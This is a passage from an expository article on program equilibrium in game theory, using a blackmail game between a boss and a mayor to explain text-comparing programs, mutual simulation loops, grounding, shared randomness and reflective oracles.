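The proof doesn't require computers, only that each side can reliably recognise what the other has submitted. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses "commitment devices", which can be newspaper advertisements, contracts or hired agents. In one of its examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If the couple's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

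Kalai and colleagues require a device to respond to the other player's device, not to the action it produces. They show why with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. If the promises refer to the prices the shops end up charging, no pair of prices can satisfy both, since each would have to be $50 below the other. If they refer to the prices printed in the advertisements, both shops charge $450. The problem with the first reading resembles that of pair 5, where each program waits for the other's output. The second reading works like text comparison, because a program's text, like a printed price, exists before anyone acts on it.

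Their theorem covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's. For example, suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. The fairest good arrangement is to let a single coin decide who fights, which gives each player 5 on average. Separate coins can't achieve this, because sometimes both players will fight and sometimes neither will. The best equal payoff from separate coins is 3.125 each, when both fight with probability 5/8, so Tennenholtz's programs can't give both players 5.

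Kalai and colleagues use a jointly controlled lottery. In a simple version, each player's device includes a randomly chosen 0 or 1. One player fights if the digits match, and the other fights if they differ. As long as either player picks their digit at random, the other can't change the odds. With such devices, every average of the game's outcomes that gives both players at least their minimax values is an equilibrium payoff.

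The extension adds nothing in the blackmail game, though. The game has only three outcomes: no blackmail, blackmail that the mayor pays and blackmail that she refuses. The boss chooses how often to blackmail and the mayor chooses how often to refuse, so they can already produce these outcomes in any proportions without a shared coin.

The devices of Kalai and colleagues are also voluntary. Each player can decline to commit and play the original game, and the other player's device can't condition on which action they then take. This gives the mayor very little protection, because the boss's device can respond to her declining as it would to any other mismatch, by blackmailing her. Her minimax value is still -10.

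All of this assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, which Ellsberg thought unrealistic. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to games in which players have private information, such as what exposure would really cost the mayor. The payoffs that conditional commitments can sustain are then the feasible ones that meet two requirements. No player may gain by acting as if their private information were different, and each player, given their own information, must get at least what the others could hold them to. The first requirement narrows the range of equilibria but doesn't single one out.

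### The cost of a stray space

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof punish every text except their own, including texts that mean the same thing. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives two examples from the prisoner's dilemma. One player might type an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The players had the same idea and wanted to cooperate, but their programs defect against each other.

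The same accident does far more damage in the blackmail game. Suppose the boss and the mayor have agreed on the text for (-5, 10), and the boss adds a space by mistake. Both programs find a mismatch, so C blackmails her and M refuses, which gives (-100, -1). This is worse for both players than their minimax values, because both programs are punishing at the same time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since an equilibrium only has to withstand a deliberate change by one player who knows exactly what the other has submitted.

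It takes only a small risk of such a mistake to undo the agreement. Let e be the probability that the boss's text contains a stray space. If the mayor submits the agreed text, she gets

-5(1 - e) - 100e = -5 - 95e

on average. If she submits a rock that always gives in, C finds a mismatch with or without the space and blackmails her, so she gets -10. The rock is better for her once e is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. For the boss, a stray space in the mayor's text matters much less. He gets 10 if her text is right and -1 if it isn't, which beats leaving her alone unless the probability of a mistake is above 10/11. As with Ellsberg's critical risks, the mayor has much more to fear from a breakdown than the boss does.

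Milder punishments would make accidents less harmful. To stop the boss from switching, M only has to refuse unfamiliar programs with a probability q high enough that he can't expect more than 10 from blackmailing her. His expected payoff is 20 - 21q, so q must be at least 10/21, or about 48%. C only has to blackmail unfamiliar programs half the time to keep the mayor at -5. If both punishments have probability 1/2, a stray space leads to (-27.5, 4.75) on average, which is much better than (-100, -1).

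But the milder punishment creates a new weakness. If C blackmails half the time whether the texts match or not, the mayor can also get -5 by using a rock that gives in to everyone. Even a tiny chance of a stray space then makes the rock the better choice for her, and a boss who expects the rock will blackmail her every time. The harsher punishment makes accidents more damaging, but it also gives her a reason to keep checking his text.

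The players can avoid accidents by talking first. Oesterheld points out that one of them can show the other the program and ask for an identical one. This works only if they can communicate and agree on an outcome, and the boss and the mayor disagree about the outcome. Writing identical programs is even harder when the programs are long and people write them independently and at different times. Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria extremely fragile for this reason, giving the example of someone in a different community who writes a slightly different version of the text-comparing program.

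A sturdier equilibrium is surprisingly hard to define. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers rely on an intuitive idea of robustness, and that a game theorist who saw their poster at a conference found it strange that nobody had turned it into a formal condition. An appealing candidate is that a program should respond only to what the other program does, however it is written, but Filan noticed that this doesn't quite cover Oesterheld's own example. The program that begins "if the programs are equal" cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against the reworded version, while the reworded version cooperates with its own copy and defects against the original. The two programs therefore behave differently, but only because each one's rule refers to its own text.

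## What happens when each program runs the other?

A stray space makes no difference to a program that runs its opponent. The trouble starts when both players submit programs of this kind, as in pair 5. If each program there runs the other on its own text, the pair comes down to this:

```
C:  run M on C's text
    output whatever M outputs

M:  run C on M's text
    output whatever C outputs
```

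Copying is sensible for both players, because matching the other's output is always a best response in the blackmail game.

Here is what happens when C starts:

```
C starts, and runs M on C's text
    M starts, and runs C on M's text
        C starts, and runs M on C's text
            M starts, and runs C on M's text
                ...
```

Each line is a new copy of a program carrying out its first instruction. A copy can't reach its second instruction until the copy below it finishes. The chain has no last copy, so no copy ever finishes or returns an output. M starts its own chain in the same way. On a real computer, every unfinished copy takes up memory, so the run would eventually crash without producing an action.

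The chain is endless only because each program runs the other on its own text. Suppose they used tests like version (b) instead, so that C runs M on the one-line program "output 1" and M runs C on the one-line program "output 0". Both programs would then halt. When M receives "output 1", it runs that program, gets 1 and gives in, so C blackmails. When C receives "output 0", it runs that program, gets 0 and holds back, so M refuses. The payoffs are (-100, -1). Each test was correct that the other program yields to a program with a fixed output, but C and M don't yield to each other because neither has a fixed output.

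### Outcomes that fit, and outcomes that the programs reach

The two instructions in pair 5 can also be treated as conditions requiring each program's output to equal the other's. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) meet these conditions. They are the original game's two equilibria in definite actions, since each program returns its owner's best response. The conditions give no reason to prefer either one. The LessWrong essay *Decision Theories* similarly points out that when a program deduces its own output, a bad self-fulfilling prophecy is as consistent as a good one.

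Now suppose M outputs the opposite of what C outputs. No pair of outputs satisfies both rules, because C's rule requires the outputs to match and M's requires them to differ. This mayor refuses every demand she receives. The conflict comes from the other half of her rule, which outputs 1 when there is no demand and has no effect on her payoff.

Or suppose M runs C, throws the result away and outputs 0. Only (0, 0) fits.

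| What M does after running C | Outcomes that fit both rules | What happens when they run |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the same as C | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Neither halts |
| Outputs the opposite | None | Neither halts |
| Outputs 0 regardless | (0, 0) | Neither halts |

The last column never changes, because C always begins by running M and M always begins by running C. Even when only one outcome fits, the programs can't find it by first running each other. If no outcome fits, the programs can't both halt, because if they did, their outputs would have to fit.

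In the middle row, C outputs nothing, because it is instructed to output the result only if its run of M ends, and that run never ends. A program doesn't have to output anything, so this isn't a paradox like "this sentence is false", which seems to need a truth value and can't have one. The game just lacks a rule for this case.

### Why no test can catch every loop

The mayor might try to avoid the loop by having M check whether C will halt before running it. This is possible for some opponents, but Turing proved in his work on the halting problem that no single method works for all of them. The pair in which one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite gives a short proof.

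Suppose someone had a halting test that took any program and any input, always finished, and was always right about whether the program would halt on that input. It would be easy to turn this into a predictor. The predictor applies the test, and if the program will halt, runs it and reports the output. If the program won't halt, it reports "none". Either way, the predictor finishes. Now give it to both players:

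```
C:  predict M's output on C's text
    if the prediction is 1: output 1
    otherwise:              output 0

M:  predict C's output on M's text
    if the prediction is 1: output 0
    otherwise:              output 1
```

The predictor always finishes, so both programs halt, and it must therefore report both outputs correctly. But then C's output would be both equal to M's and the opposite of it, which is impossible, so the halting test can't exist.

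Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything a player would want to know about an opponent. It covers any property that depends on what a program does, not how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No general method can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Gives in to C" is one example. For any program Q, we can write a mayor's program that runs Q and then outputs 1. This program gives in to C exactly when Q halts, so a perfect test for giving in would also be a perfect halting test.

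These theorems rule out a method that always finishes and is never wrong, whatever the opponent. They still allow methods that sometimes fail. Running the opponent, for example, gives the right output whenever the opponent produces one. In *Decision Theories*, which describes an imagined tournament between programs that can read each other's code, a well-written inference method returns either a correct answer or "Unknown", a sloppy one can run forever, and a bad one is sometimes wrong. According to the essay, inference may fail when two programs each try to deduce the other's output.

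A program that gets "Unknown" still has to act. The first candidate in the essay falls back on a Nash equilibrium strategy, which the essay describes as a decent backup. This could be disastrous in the blackmail game, where "blackmail" belongs to one equilibrium and "refuse" to another. The boss and the mayor could each play an equilibrium strategy and end up at (-100, -1).

Another way round Rice's theorem is to test for a cruder property. Cooper and colleagues wanted their programs to detect whether an opponent's output depended on its private random numbers. No general test can do that, so the programs check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. An opponent that reads a number and then ignores it also fails, but the programs don't have to work out what the number was for.

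### What should an endless run be worth?

Whoever sets up the model has to decide what outcome the players get from pairs like pair 5, and each of the usual choices changes what the players can do without penalty.

Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined. When they ask whether a player could do better with another program, they consider only programs that halt against the opponent's and against which the opponent's halts. Without further restrictions, this would make almost anything stable. Suppose both players submit this text:

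```
C and M:
if the other program's text differs from this text:
    loop forever
otherwise:
    if I act for the boss:   output 1
    if I act for the mayor:  output 0
```

The payoffs are (-100, -1). If either player switches to another program, the other's program loops forever, so the definition doesn't count the switch as an alternative. The worst outcome in the table would therefore be an equilibrium, even though the boss could have left her alone. For more general programs, Cooper and colleagues add restrictions to stop players from "strategically not halting".

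Duclaux and colleagues avoid endless mutual simulation by admitting only a set of programs that all halt against each other. Nobody can then submit a program that loops on purpose, but whoever chooses the set gains influence over the game, because the set can't include two programs that would loop against each other. The rule is also hard to enforce because, by Rice's theorem, an organiser can't always tell whether a submitted program belongs to the set. In practice, the organiser has to restrict the programming language or require some guarantee with each program. Duclaux and colleagues mostly study programs that search for proofs about each other, partly because naive mutual simulation can go on forever.

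The remaining choice is to give endless runs a payoff. A contest might void any round in which a program fails to finish and give both players 0. In the blackmail game, the mayor can then guarantee herself 0, her highest possible payoff, by submitting an endless loop, so the boss gains nothing from blackmail in any equilibrium.

If looping instead gives both players a terrible payoff, say -1,000 each, it becomes a threat. The mayor can submit a program that loops unless the boss's program is a rock that leaves her alone. The boss can submit one that loops unless the mayor's is a rock that gives in. They have the same dispute as before, and each gets -1,000 if neither backs down.

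Penalising only the player whose program fails to halt seems fairer, and is close to Tennenholtz's suggestion of a very low payoff for faulty programs, but a program can fail to halt because of a trap in the other one. Suppose M loops when it receives the text "output 1" and refuses every other program. Version (b) of the conditioner runs M on that text, so C never halts, while M receives C's text and halts normally. The boss is then penalised for a loop that the mayor wrote. The mayor is taking a risk, though, because her own program loops if the boss submits the one-line rock.

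An organiser could also treat silence as an action. A mayor who never answers has not paid, so her silence would naturally count as a refusal. If the boss's silence means that he makes no demand, pair 5 ends at (0, 0). But if he has given the secrets to a newspaper that will print them unless he calls to say she has paid, his silence could count as blackmail, and the same two programs would then lead to (-100, -1).

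### Time limits

A program may never finish, so any practical rule for running one needs a deadline. Suppose each program runs the other for a limited number of steps. If it gets an output in time, it copies that output, as before. Otherwise it outputs its default action, which is to blackmail for C and to refuse for M.

Simulating a program takes longer than running it directly. Suppose each simulated step takes ten steps, ignoring the few needed to start and finish, and that M has 1,000 steps and C has a million. M can simulate only 100 of C's steps before its time runs out, and at that point the simulated C is still running M. M therefore outputs its default, 0. C needs about 10,000 steps to simulate M's whole run, well within its limit. It gets 0 from the simulation and outputs 0, so the boss leaves the mayor alone.

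With the budgets reversed, C times out and blackmails. M has time to run C to the end, gets 1 and gives in, for payoffs of (-10, 20). The program with the smaller budget can't finish running the other, so it behaves like a commit-rock, and the program with the larger budget adapts to it. With these defaults, the player with less computing time gets the outcome they prefer.

Equal budgets are the worst case because each program would need ten times its own budget to see the other finish. Both time out, so C blackmails and M refuses. If M has 1,000 steps, any budget for C between 100 and 10,000 leads to the same outcome, (-100, -1).

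All of this assumes that the programs count their own steps. If they used a clock instead, the copy of M inside C would run more slowly than the real M and might stop at a different point, so C could get an output that M never gives in the game.

The advantage of having less time also depends on the defaults, as these payoffs show:

| Defaults | Mayor has far less time | Boss has far less time | Similar budgets |
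|---|---|---|---|
| He blackmails, she refuses | (0, 0) | (-10, 20) | (-100, -1) |
| He holds back, she gives in | (-10, 20) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| He blackmails, she gives in | (-10, 20) | (-10, 20) | (-10, 20) |
| He holds back, she refuses | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If both defaults are mild, as in the second row, the player with more time wins. In the last two rows the budgets don't matter, because the defaults already form an equilibrium. A mayor who knows she has far less time should choose refusal as her default, and if she has far more, her default is never used. If the budgets are similar, both programs time out, and choosing the defaults is the original blackmail game again.

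A player can also cut their own budget. A program with no time to run the other is a rock, so if both players cut their budgets to nothing and keep the tough defaults, the result is pair 4. Fixed deadlines make the programs halt, but the players still have to settle who yields. With random cut-offs, which end a chain of simulations with a small probability at each step, neither program needs a much larger budget than the other.

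A related puzzle in decision theory is the "agent simulates predictor" problem, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. In the variant, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and find out whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by a short argument that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that reliably took only the closed box would have got $1,000,000.

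The agent is in much the same position as a mayor with a million computing steps facing a boss with a thousand. Both lose because they find out what the other side has done and then choose the best response to it. The extra computing power does no harm by itself, since the mayor could still submit a program that ignores C and refuses. The two cases differ in that the predictor learns something true about the agent from its short argument, whereas the boss's program blackmails only because it ran out of time. It would do the same to any mayor's program that took too long to run, even one that was going to refuse.

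### Conditional cooperators

Philosophers encountered the same loop when asking whether it can be rational to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever benefits them most, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate. When people in a prisoner's dilemma can recognise each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers can do better because others are willing to cooperate with them.

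But the description seems circular when two of them meet, because whether the first will cooperate depends on whether the second will, which depends on whether the first will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the description, just as (1, 1) and (0, 0) both fit pair 5. If each has to predict the other before deciding, they may never decide. Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, called this difficulty Gauthier's "coherence problem" and discussed solutions by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Peter Danielson.

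In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson took Gauthier's idea literally and wrote the players as computer programs that could recognise each other's strategies and met only once. He thought Gauthier's cooperators were too generous, because they cooperated even with players who would have cooperated whatever they did. His alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, exploits those players and cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own.

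In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994) argued that two of Gauthier's cooperators have no difficulty, because either can safely cooperate first and the other will follow, but that two reciprocal cooperators are stuck, because neither can risk going first against someone ready to exploit it. This is a reasonable account of two people who can take turns. When two programs run each other, however, neither can output anything first, so even Gauthier's version loops.

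Philipps found a similar stalemate in Chicken between two "bullies", who each swerve if the other drives straight and drive straight if the other swerves. Two outcomes are consistent with these rules, with a different driver swerving in each. But if the bullies are identical programs, with no source of randomness and nothing to tell them apart, they must output the same action, so they can't reach either outcome. One of them could adopt a more advanced rule that drives straight against simple bullies, but if the other does the same, they are stuck again.

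To break such ties, Philipps suggested a default: when two players follow the same rule and the rule doesn't determine what they should do, they cooperate. Danielson had already proposed a narrower version. Applying Philipps's default to programs requires recognising when two rules are the same. This is easy if the programs' texts are identical, but by Rice's theorem it is impossible in general if the programs only behave alike. The players must also agree on which outcome counts as cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma they do, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In pair 5, C and M follow the same rule, but the boss wants the tie to break towards (1, 1) and the mayor wants (0, 0).

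## How can programs that simulate each other be made to halt?

A little randomness is enough to stop two programs from running each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed this program for the prisoner's dilemma, where e is a small probability such as 0.1:

```
with probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program on this program's text
    output whatever it outputs
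```

The program is grounded, which means that it sometimes outputs a default action without running its opponent. Here the default is to cooperate.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each copy has probability e of ending the chain, so the chain goes beyond n copies with probability (1 - e)^n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. When e is 0.1, only about one chain in 200 goes beyond 50 copies. Let N be the average number of copies in a chain, including the first. The first copy always runs, and with probability 1 - e it starts another chain with the same average length, so N = 1 + (1 - e)N, which gives N = 1/e. When e is 0.1, the average is ten copies, nine of which are simulations.

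The last copy in the chain cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on back to the first. The two programs therefore cooperate however long the chain is.

When both players run the grounded program, neither gains by switching to another. In the version of the dilemma that Filan discusses with Oesterheld, each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. A player who switches to a program that defects with probability d gains d dollars on average. But the other player's grounded program copies a defection with probability 1 - e, which costs the player who switched an average of 3(1 - e)d dollars. With e = 0.1, each dollar gained by defecting costs $2.70. Defecting is profitable only if e is above 2/3.

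Because the program responds only to its opponent's outputs, this equilibrium still holds if the opponent's source code contains a stray space, which would break an equilibrium based on comparing text. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the program also cooperates with some programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

The idea comes from tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's default action replaces the first round, and its simulation of the opponent replaces the last move. Oesterheld's general construction extends this to other two-player games by turning any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program for a game played once.

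Filan objected that the method is wasteful, since a smaller e makes the programs call each other more times to reach the same answer. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that the software that prepares the programs to run could recognise simple cases and skip the calls. Filan also objected that the grounded program cooperates with a rock that always cooperates, even though it could safely exploit the rock. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a fault. A player might choose at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. A program that meets the first one may then be inside a later program's simulation, and if it defects there, the later program will defect against it.

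### Grounding in the blackmail game

Here are the copying programs from pair 5 with grounding added:

```
C:  with probability e:  output C's default
    otherwise:           run M on C's text, output the result

M:  with probability e:  output M's default
    otherwise:           run C on M's text, output the result
```

If both defaults are 0, every chain ends in a 0 and the copies pass it back, so the outcome is always (0, 0) and the boss leaves the mayor alone. If both are 1, the outcome is always (1, 1) and the mayor pays.

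Now suppose C's default is to blackmail and M's is to refuse. C's output then depends on whether a copy of C or a copy of M ends the chain. Write c for the probability that C outputs 1 and m for the probability that M does. C outputs 1 if it is grounded, or if it isn't and the simulated M outputs 1. M outputs 1 only if it isn't grounded and the simulated C outputs 1. So

c = e + (1 - e)m
m = (1 - e)c.

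Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = e + (1 - e)²c, and solving this gives

P(C = 1) = c = 1/(2 - e)
P(M = 1) = m = (1 - e)/(2 - e).

With e = 0.1, C blackmails with probability 0.526 and M gives in with probability 0.474. Each program's own default is slightly more likely to determine its output because the program has the first chance to end its chain of simulations.

The two outputs are independent if the programs make separate random draws. C runs a copy of M that makes its own draws, and the real M then draws again. C may therefore blackmail because the simulated mayor gave in, even though the real one will refuse. The probability that C blackmails and the mayor refuses is 0.526 × 0.526, or about 27.7%. She pays 24.9% of the time, and there is no blackmail the other 47.4%. The average payoffs are about (-30.2, 4.7). Making e smaller hardly changes this, since the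 probabilities of blackmail and refusal both approach one half and the payoffs approach (-27.5, 4.75).

Grounding makes the programs halt, but the dispute has moved to the choice of default. These are the payoffs when e is 0.1:

| | M's default is to give in | M's default is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| C's default is to blackmail | (-10, 20) | (-30.2, 4.7) |
| C's default is to hold back | (-24.9, 4.8) | (0, 0) |

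If the players could choose only their defaults, the boss would choose blackmail whatever he expected from the mayor, because 20 is better than 4.8 and 4.7 is better than 0. Her best reply would be to give in. This is worse for her than the original game, which also had equilibria without blackmail. Copying discourages defection in the prisoner's dilemma because the copier defects in return. But in the blackmail game, a mayor who copies usually pays a boss who blackmails her, so copying encourages blackmail.

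She could submit a rock that always refuses instead of a copier. Against a C whose default is to blackmail, this gets her -100e, because C blackmails only when it is grounded. If e is below 0.1, that is better than paying 10 every time. If both programs are copiers whose default is 0, the boss can switch to a blackmailing rock and get 20(1 - e) - e, which is 17.9 when e is 0.1. So when e is below 0.1, neither pair of matching defaults is a program equilibrium.

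### Why one simulation may not be enough

Suppose the boss and the mayor want to keep to the compromise at (-5, 10), where he blackmails half the time and she always pays. If M runs C once and gets a 1, the boss could be following the compromise or blackmailing every time. M would need more information about C's behaviour to distinguish the two.

Games with three players can have a similar problem. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Cooper and colleagues show that it can be enough for each program to copy one other player chosen at random, because defecting punishes everyone. In another of their games, the first player can punish only by transferring 3 units from one of the other two players to the other. If the first player's program simulates only the second player and finds a defection, it can't determine whether the second player started it or was responding to the third, so it needs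 to simulate both.

But running two programs makes the number of simulations explode. Each copy starts two more with probability 1 - e, so the average number of copies is multiplied by 2(1 - e) at every level. With e = 0.1, this gives 1.8 copies at the first level, 3.24 at the second and more than 600 at the eleventh. The programs may never halt either. A program halts if it is grounded, or if both of the simulations it starts halt, so its probability h of halting satisfies

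h = e + (1 - e)h².

The equation for the probability of halting has two solutions, 1 and e/(1 - e). When e is below 1/2, the smaller solution is the actual probability, because adding one level of simulation at a time raises the probability from e towards e/(1 - e) but never past it. With e = 0.1, the program halts only one time in nine. If e were above 1/2, the programs would halt with probability 1, but they would ignore each other more than half the time.

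### A shared list of random numbers

The simulations multiply because each copy stops or continues independently of the others. Cooper and colleagues make them stop together by giving every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. When one program runs another, it passes on the list with some numbers removed from the front. The first number below a threshold e determines where the simulations end.

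Suppose e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so C runs both programs, including a copy of itself, on the list that starts at 0.04. Both stop immediately and output their opening actions, which form round one. C also runs both programs on the list that starts at 0.35. These copies compute round one themselves and respond to it, which gives round two. C then chooses its real action in response to both rounds. M has the same list, so it computes the same two rounds before it acts.

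Every simulation gets a shorter list of numbers than the program that started it, so the process has to end. A simulated program's input doesn't show how many numbers have been removed, or whether later rounds will follow. The program is therefore in the position of a player in a repeated game that ends with probability e after each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that if all but one of the programs are of this kind and use the same e, each player's expected payoff is e times the corresponding strategies' total expected payoff in the repeated game. Since the repeated game lasts 1/e rounds on average, this is roughly the payoff per round.

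The programs can now use strategies that depend on the whole history. For example, C could blackmail only in odd-numbered rounds, while M pays until C blackmails in an even-numbered round and refuses from then on. If M refuses a demand it should have paid, C blackmails in every later round. With e = 0.1, the real action falls in an odd round with probability 1/(2 - e), so the payoffs are about (-5.3, 10.5), and they approach (-5, 10) as e gets smaller. If the boss switches to a rock that blackmails in every round, M refuses from round three onwards, and the boss's average payoff drops from 10.5 to about 3.

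Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. If the players could obtain certain payoffs with a shared coin, and those payoffs give each player strictly more than their minimax value, then a small enough e makes the payoffs stable. In the blackmail game, the mayor must get more than -10 and the boss more than 0. This leaves out (-10, 20) and (0, 0), but pairs of rocks already achieve those. The result covers nearly all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can achieve, without requiring players to submit identical texts.

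The programs have to agree on a source of random numbers and on how to use it. Oesterheld told Filan that the programs still halt if their values of e differ slightly, but that they no longer match a repeated game. The proof also requires programs to punish any program that uses private random numbers. Oesterheld's example is a thief who picks at random which of 20 things to steal, where the others can stop the theft only by guarding the item he chose. He accepted that some private randomness is harmless and that a more robust scheme might allow it.

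The programs also repeat a lot of work. With two players, a program whose list has T numbers before the cut-off makes 3^T calls, including the first. When T is 20, which is not unusual with e = 0.1, this is about 3.5 billion calls. The programs halt with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite. Most of the calls are duplicates, because each earlier round has only two different simulations. Memoization, storing each result and looking it up the next time, reduces the 3.5 billion calls to 41. Cooper and colleagues prove that it makes the average running time finite, and that this time grows only as a power of 1/e if the strategies are quick to compute.

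In recursive joint simulation, which Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2024, the players share a device that coordinates the simulations, so their programs don't have to. The boss and the mayor would watch a simulation of their encounter before acting. With probability 1 - e, the simulated boss and mayor would also have such a device, and would first watch a simulation of their own. Each encounter starts at most one more, so the chain ends with probability 1, and both players see the same history. The device also gives a full folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as roughly a decentralised version of this device.

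### Three pirates without a shared list

If each program has only a private list, it can pass shortened versions to its simulations, so the programs still halt. But the simulated history now differs from program to program, which makes some punishments unreliable.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers. If two do, all three pirates get 9, whatever the third does. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates must both hire one.

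With a shared list, pirates 2 and 3 see the same defection and respond together. Now suppose the lists are private and pirate 1 submits a program that defects if the number just after the cut-off in whatever list it receives is below 3/4, and otherwise cooperates. The other programs only remove numbers from before the cut-off, so every simulation that uses the same list gives the same result. With probability 3/4, pirate 2 sees pirate 1 defect in every round, and otherwise in none. The same is true for pirate 3, independently of what pirate 2 sees.

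If both respond to a defection by hiring a lawyer, they do so together only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If they respond by defecting themselves, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Full cooperation is therefore unstable for these programs, although Tennenholtz's programs can sustain it because they compare texts instead of sampling behaviour.

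The same trick doesn't help the boss much. Suppose he and the mayor have agreed on the alternating rounds above, e is very small, and he switches to a program that blackmails in every round with probability q and otherwise keeps to the agreement. M catches him with probability close to q, independently of whether he is really cheating. His payoff is about

((1 + q)/2)(20 - 21q) = 10 - q/2 - 10.5q²,

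which is less than 10. He loses because the mayor can punish him on her own.

More flexible programs can sometimes do better than grounded ones. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Any money sent is doubled, and player 2 either returns $4 of the $6 or keeps it all. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if the simulation returns the $4. A player 2 who keeps everything a quarter of the time then gets $2.25 on average, which beats the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program runs player 2's twice and insists on two fair results, being greedy with probability q brings player 2

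(1 - q)²(2 + 4q),

which is never more than $2. Two runs are safe here because player 2 can submit a rock that is always fair and doesn't run anything in return.

Even so, no program that only simulates its opponents can sustain the pirates' cooperation from private lists. Cooper and colleagues measure how deep each program's simulations go. A program can be written so that it defects only at or beyond a given depth, and another program can detect this only if its own simulations go at least one level deeper. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. To stop pirate 1 from defecting at depth t, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1, and stopping this would require pirate 1 to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

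Nobody has worked out exactly which payoffs programs can sustain by simulating each other without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues give conditions for their grounded programs, and a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action. They have only partial results for simulating programs in general. Oesterheld thought the question was open even for two players, including whether simulation can sustain every efficient outcome that gives both players more than their minimax values.

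### Reflective oracles

Another solution is to replace simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. An oracle that only determined whether ordinary programs halt wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't predict programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that can answer questions about such programs.

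A program gives the oracle the text of another program and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the other program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose randomly.

This exception handles the earlier pair in which C copies M and M does the opposite of C, so that no fixed outputs satisfy both rules. Suppose each program asks the oracle whether the other outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. C outputs 1 if the answer is yes, and M outputs 1 if the answer is no. The answers are consistent only if the oracle answers both questions at random, with equal chances of yes and no. Each program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions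 consistently. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain self-referring conditions have a solution.

Now suppose both programs look for best responses. Blackmail is worthwhile if the mayor gives in with probability greater than 1/21, so C queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/21. Giving in is strictly better for the mayor if there is any chance of blackmail, so M queries the oracle about whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 0. Each program outputs 1 if the answer is yes. In any consistent solution, either both programs output 1, or C never blackmails and M gives in with probability at most 1/21. These solutions are exactly the equilibria of the original blackmail game.

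Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that programs that use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. In the blackmail game, both programs halt after asking the oracle one question, and neither needs a default. But whether the boss gets 20 or nothing depends on which oracle they consult, and neither player chooses the oracle.

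No ordinary program can replace the oracle for every question. Suppose program A outputs 1 slightly more than half the time if program B eventually outputs 1, slightly less than half the time if B outputs 0, and exactly half the time if B never halts. The oracle's correct answer about A at p = 1/2 depends on what B eventually outputs. An ordinary program couldn't wait for B to halt, because it would have to answer even if B ran forever, and if it answered before B halted, it might be wrong.

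The oracle's answers are easier to find for a limited set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite set of questions into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria supply the answers, provided that each program in the set asks a limited number of questions, all from the same set. For the two questions that the boss and the mayor ask, this construction gives a game with six players. A computer can solve the game, but whoever runs the computation must then choose which equilibrium to use.

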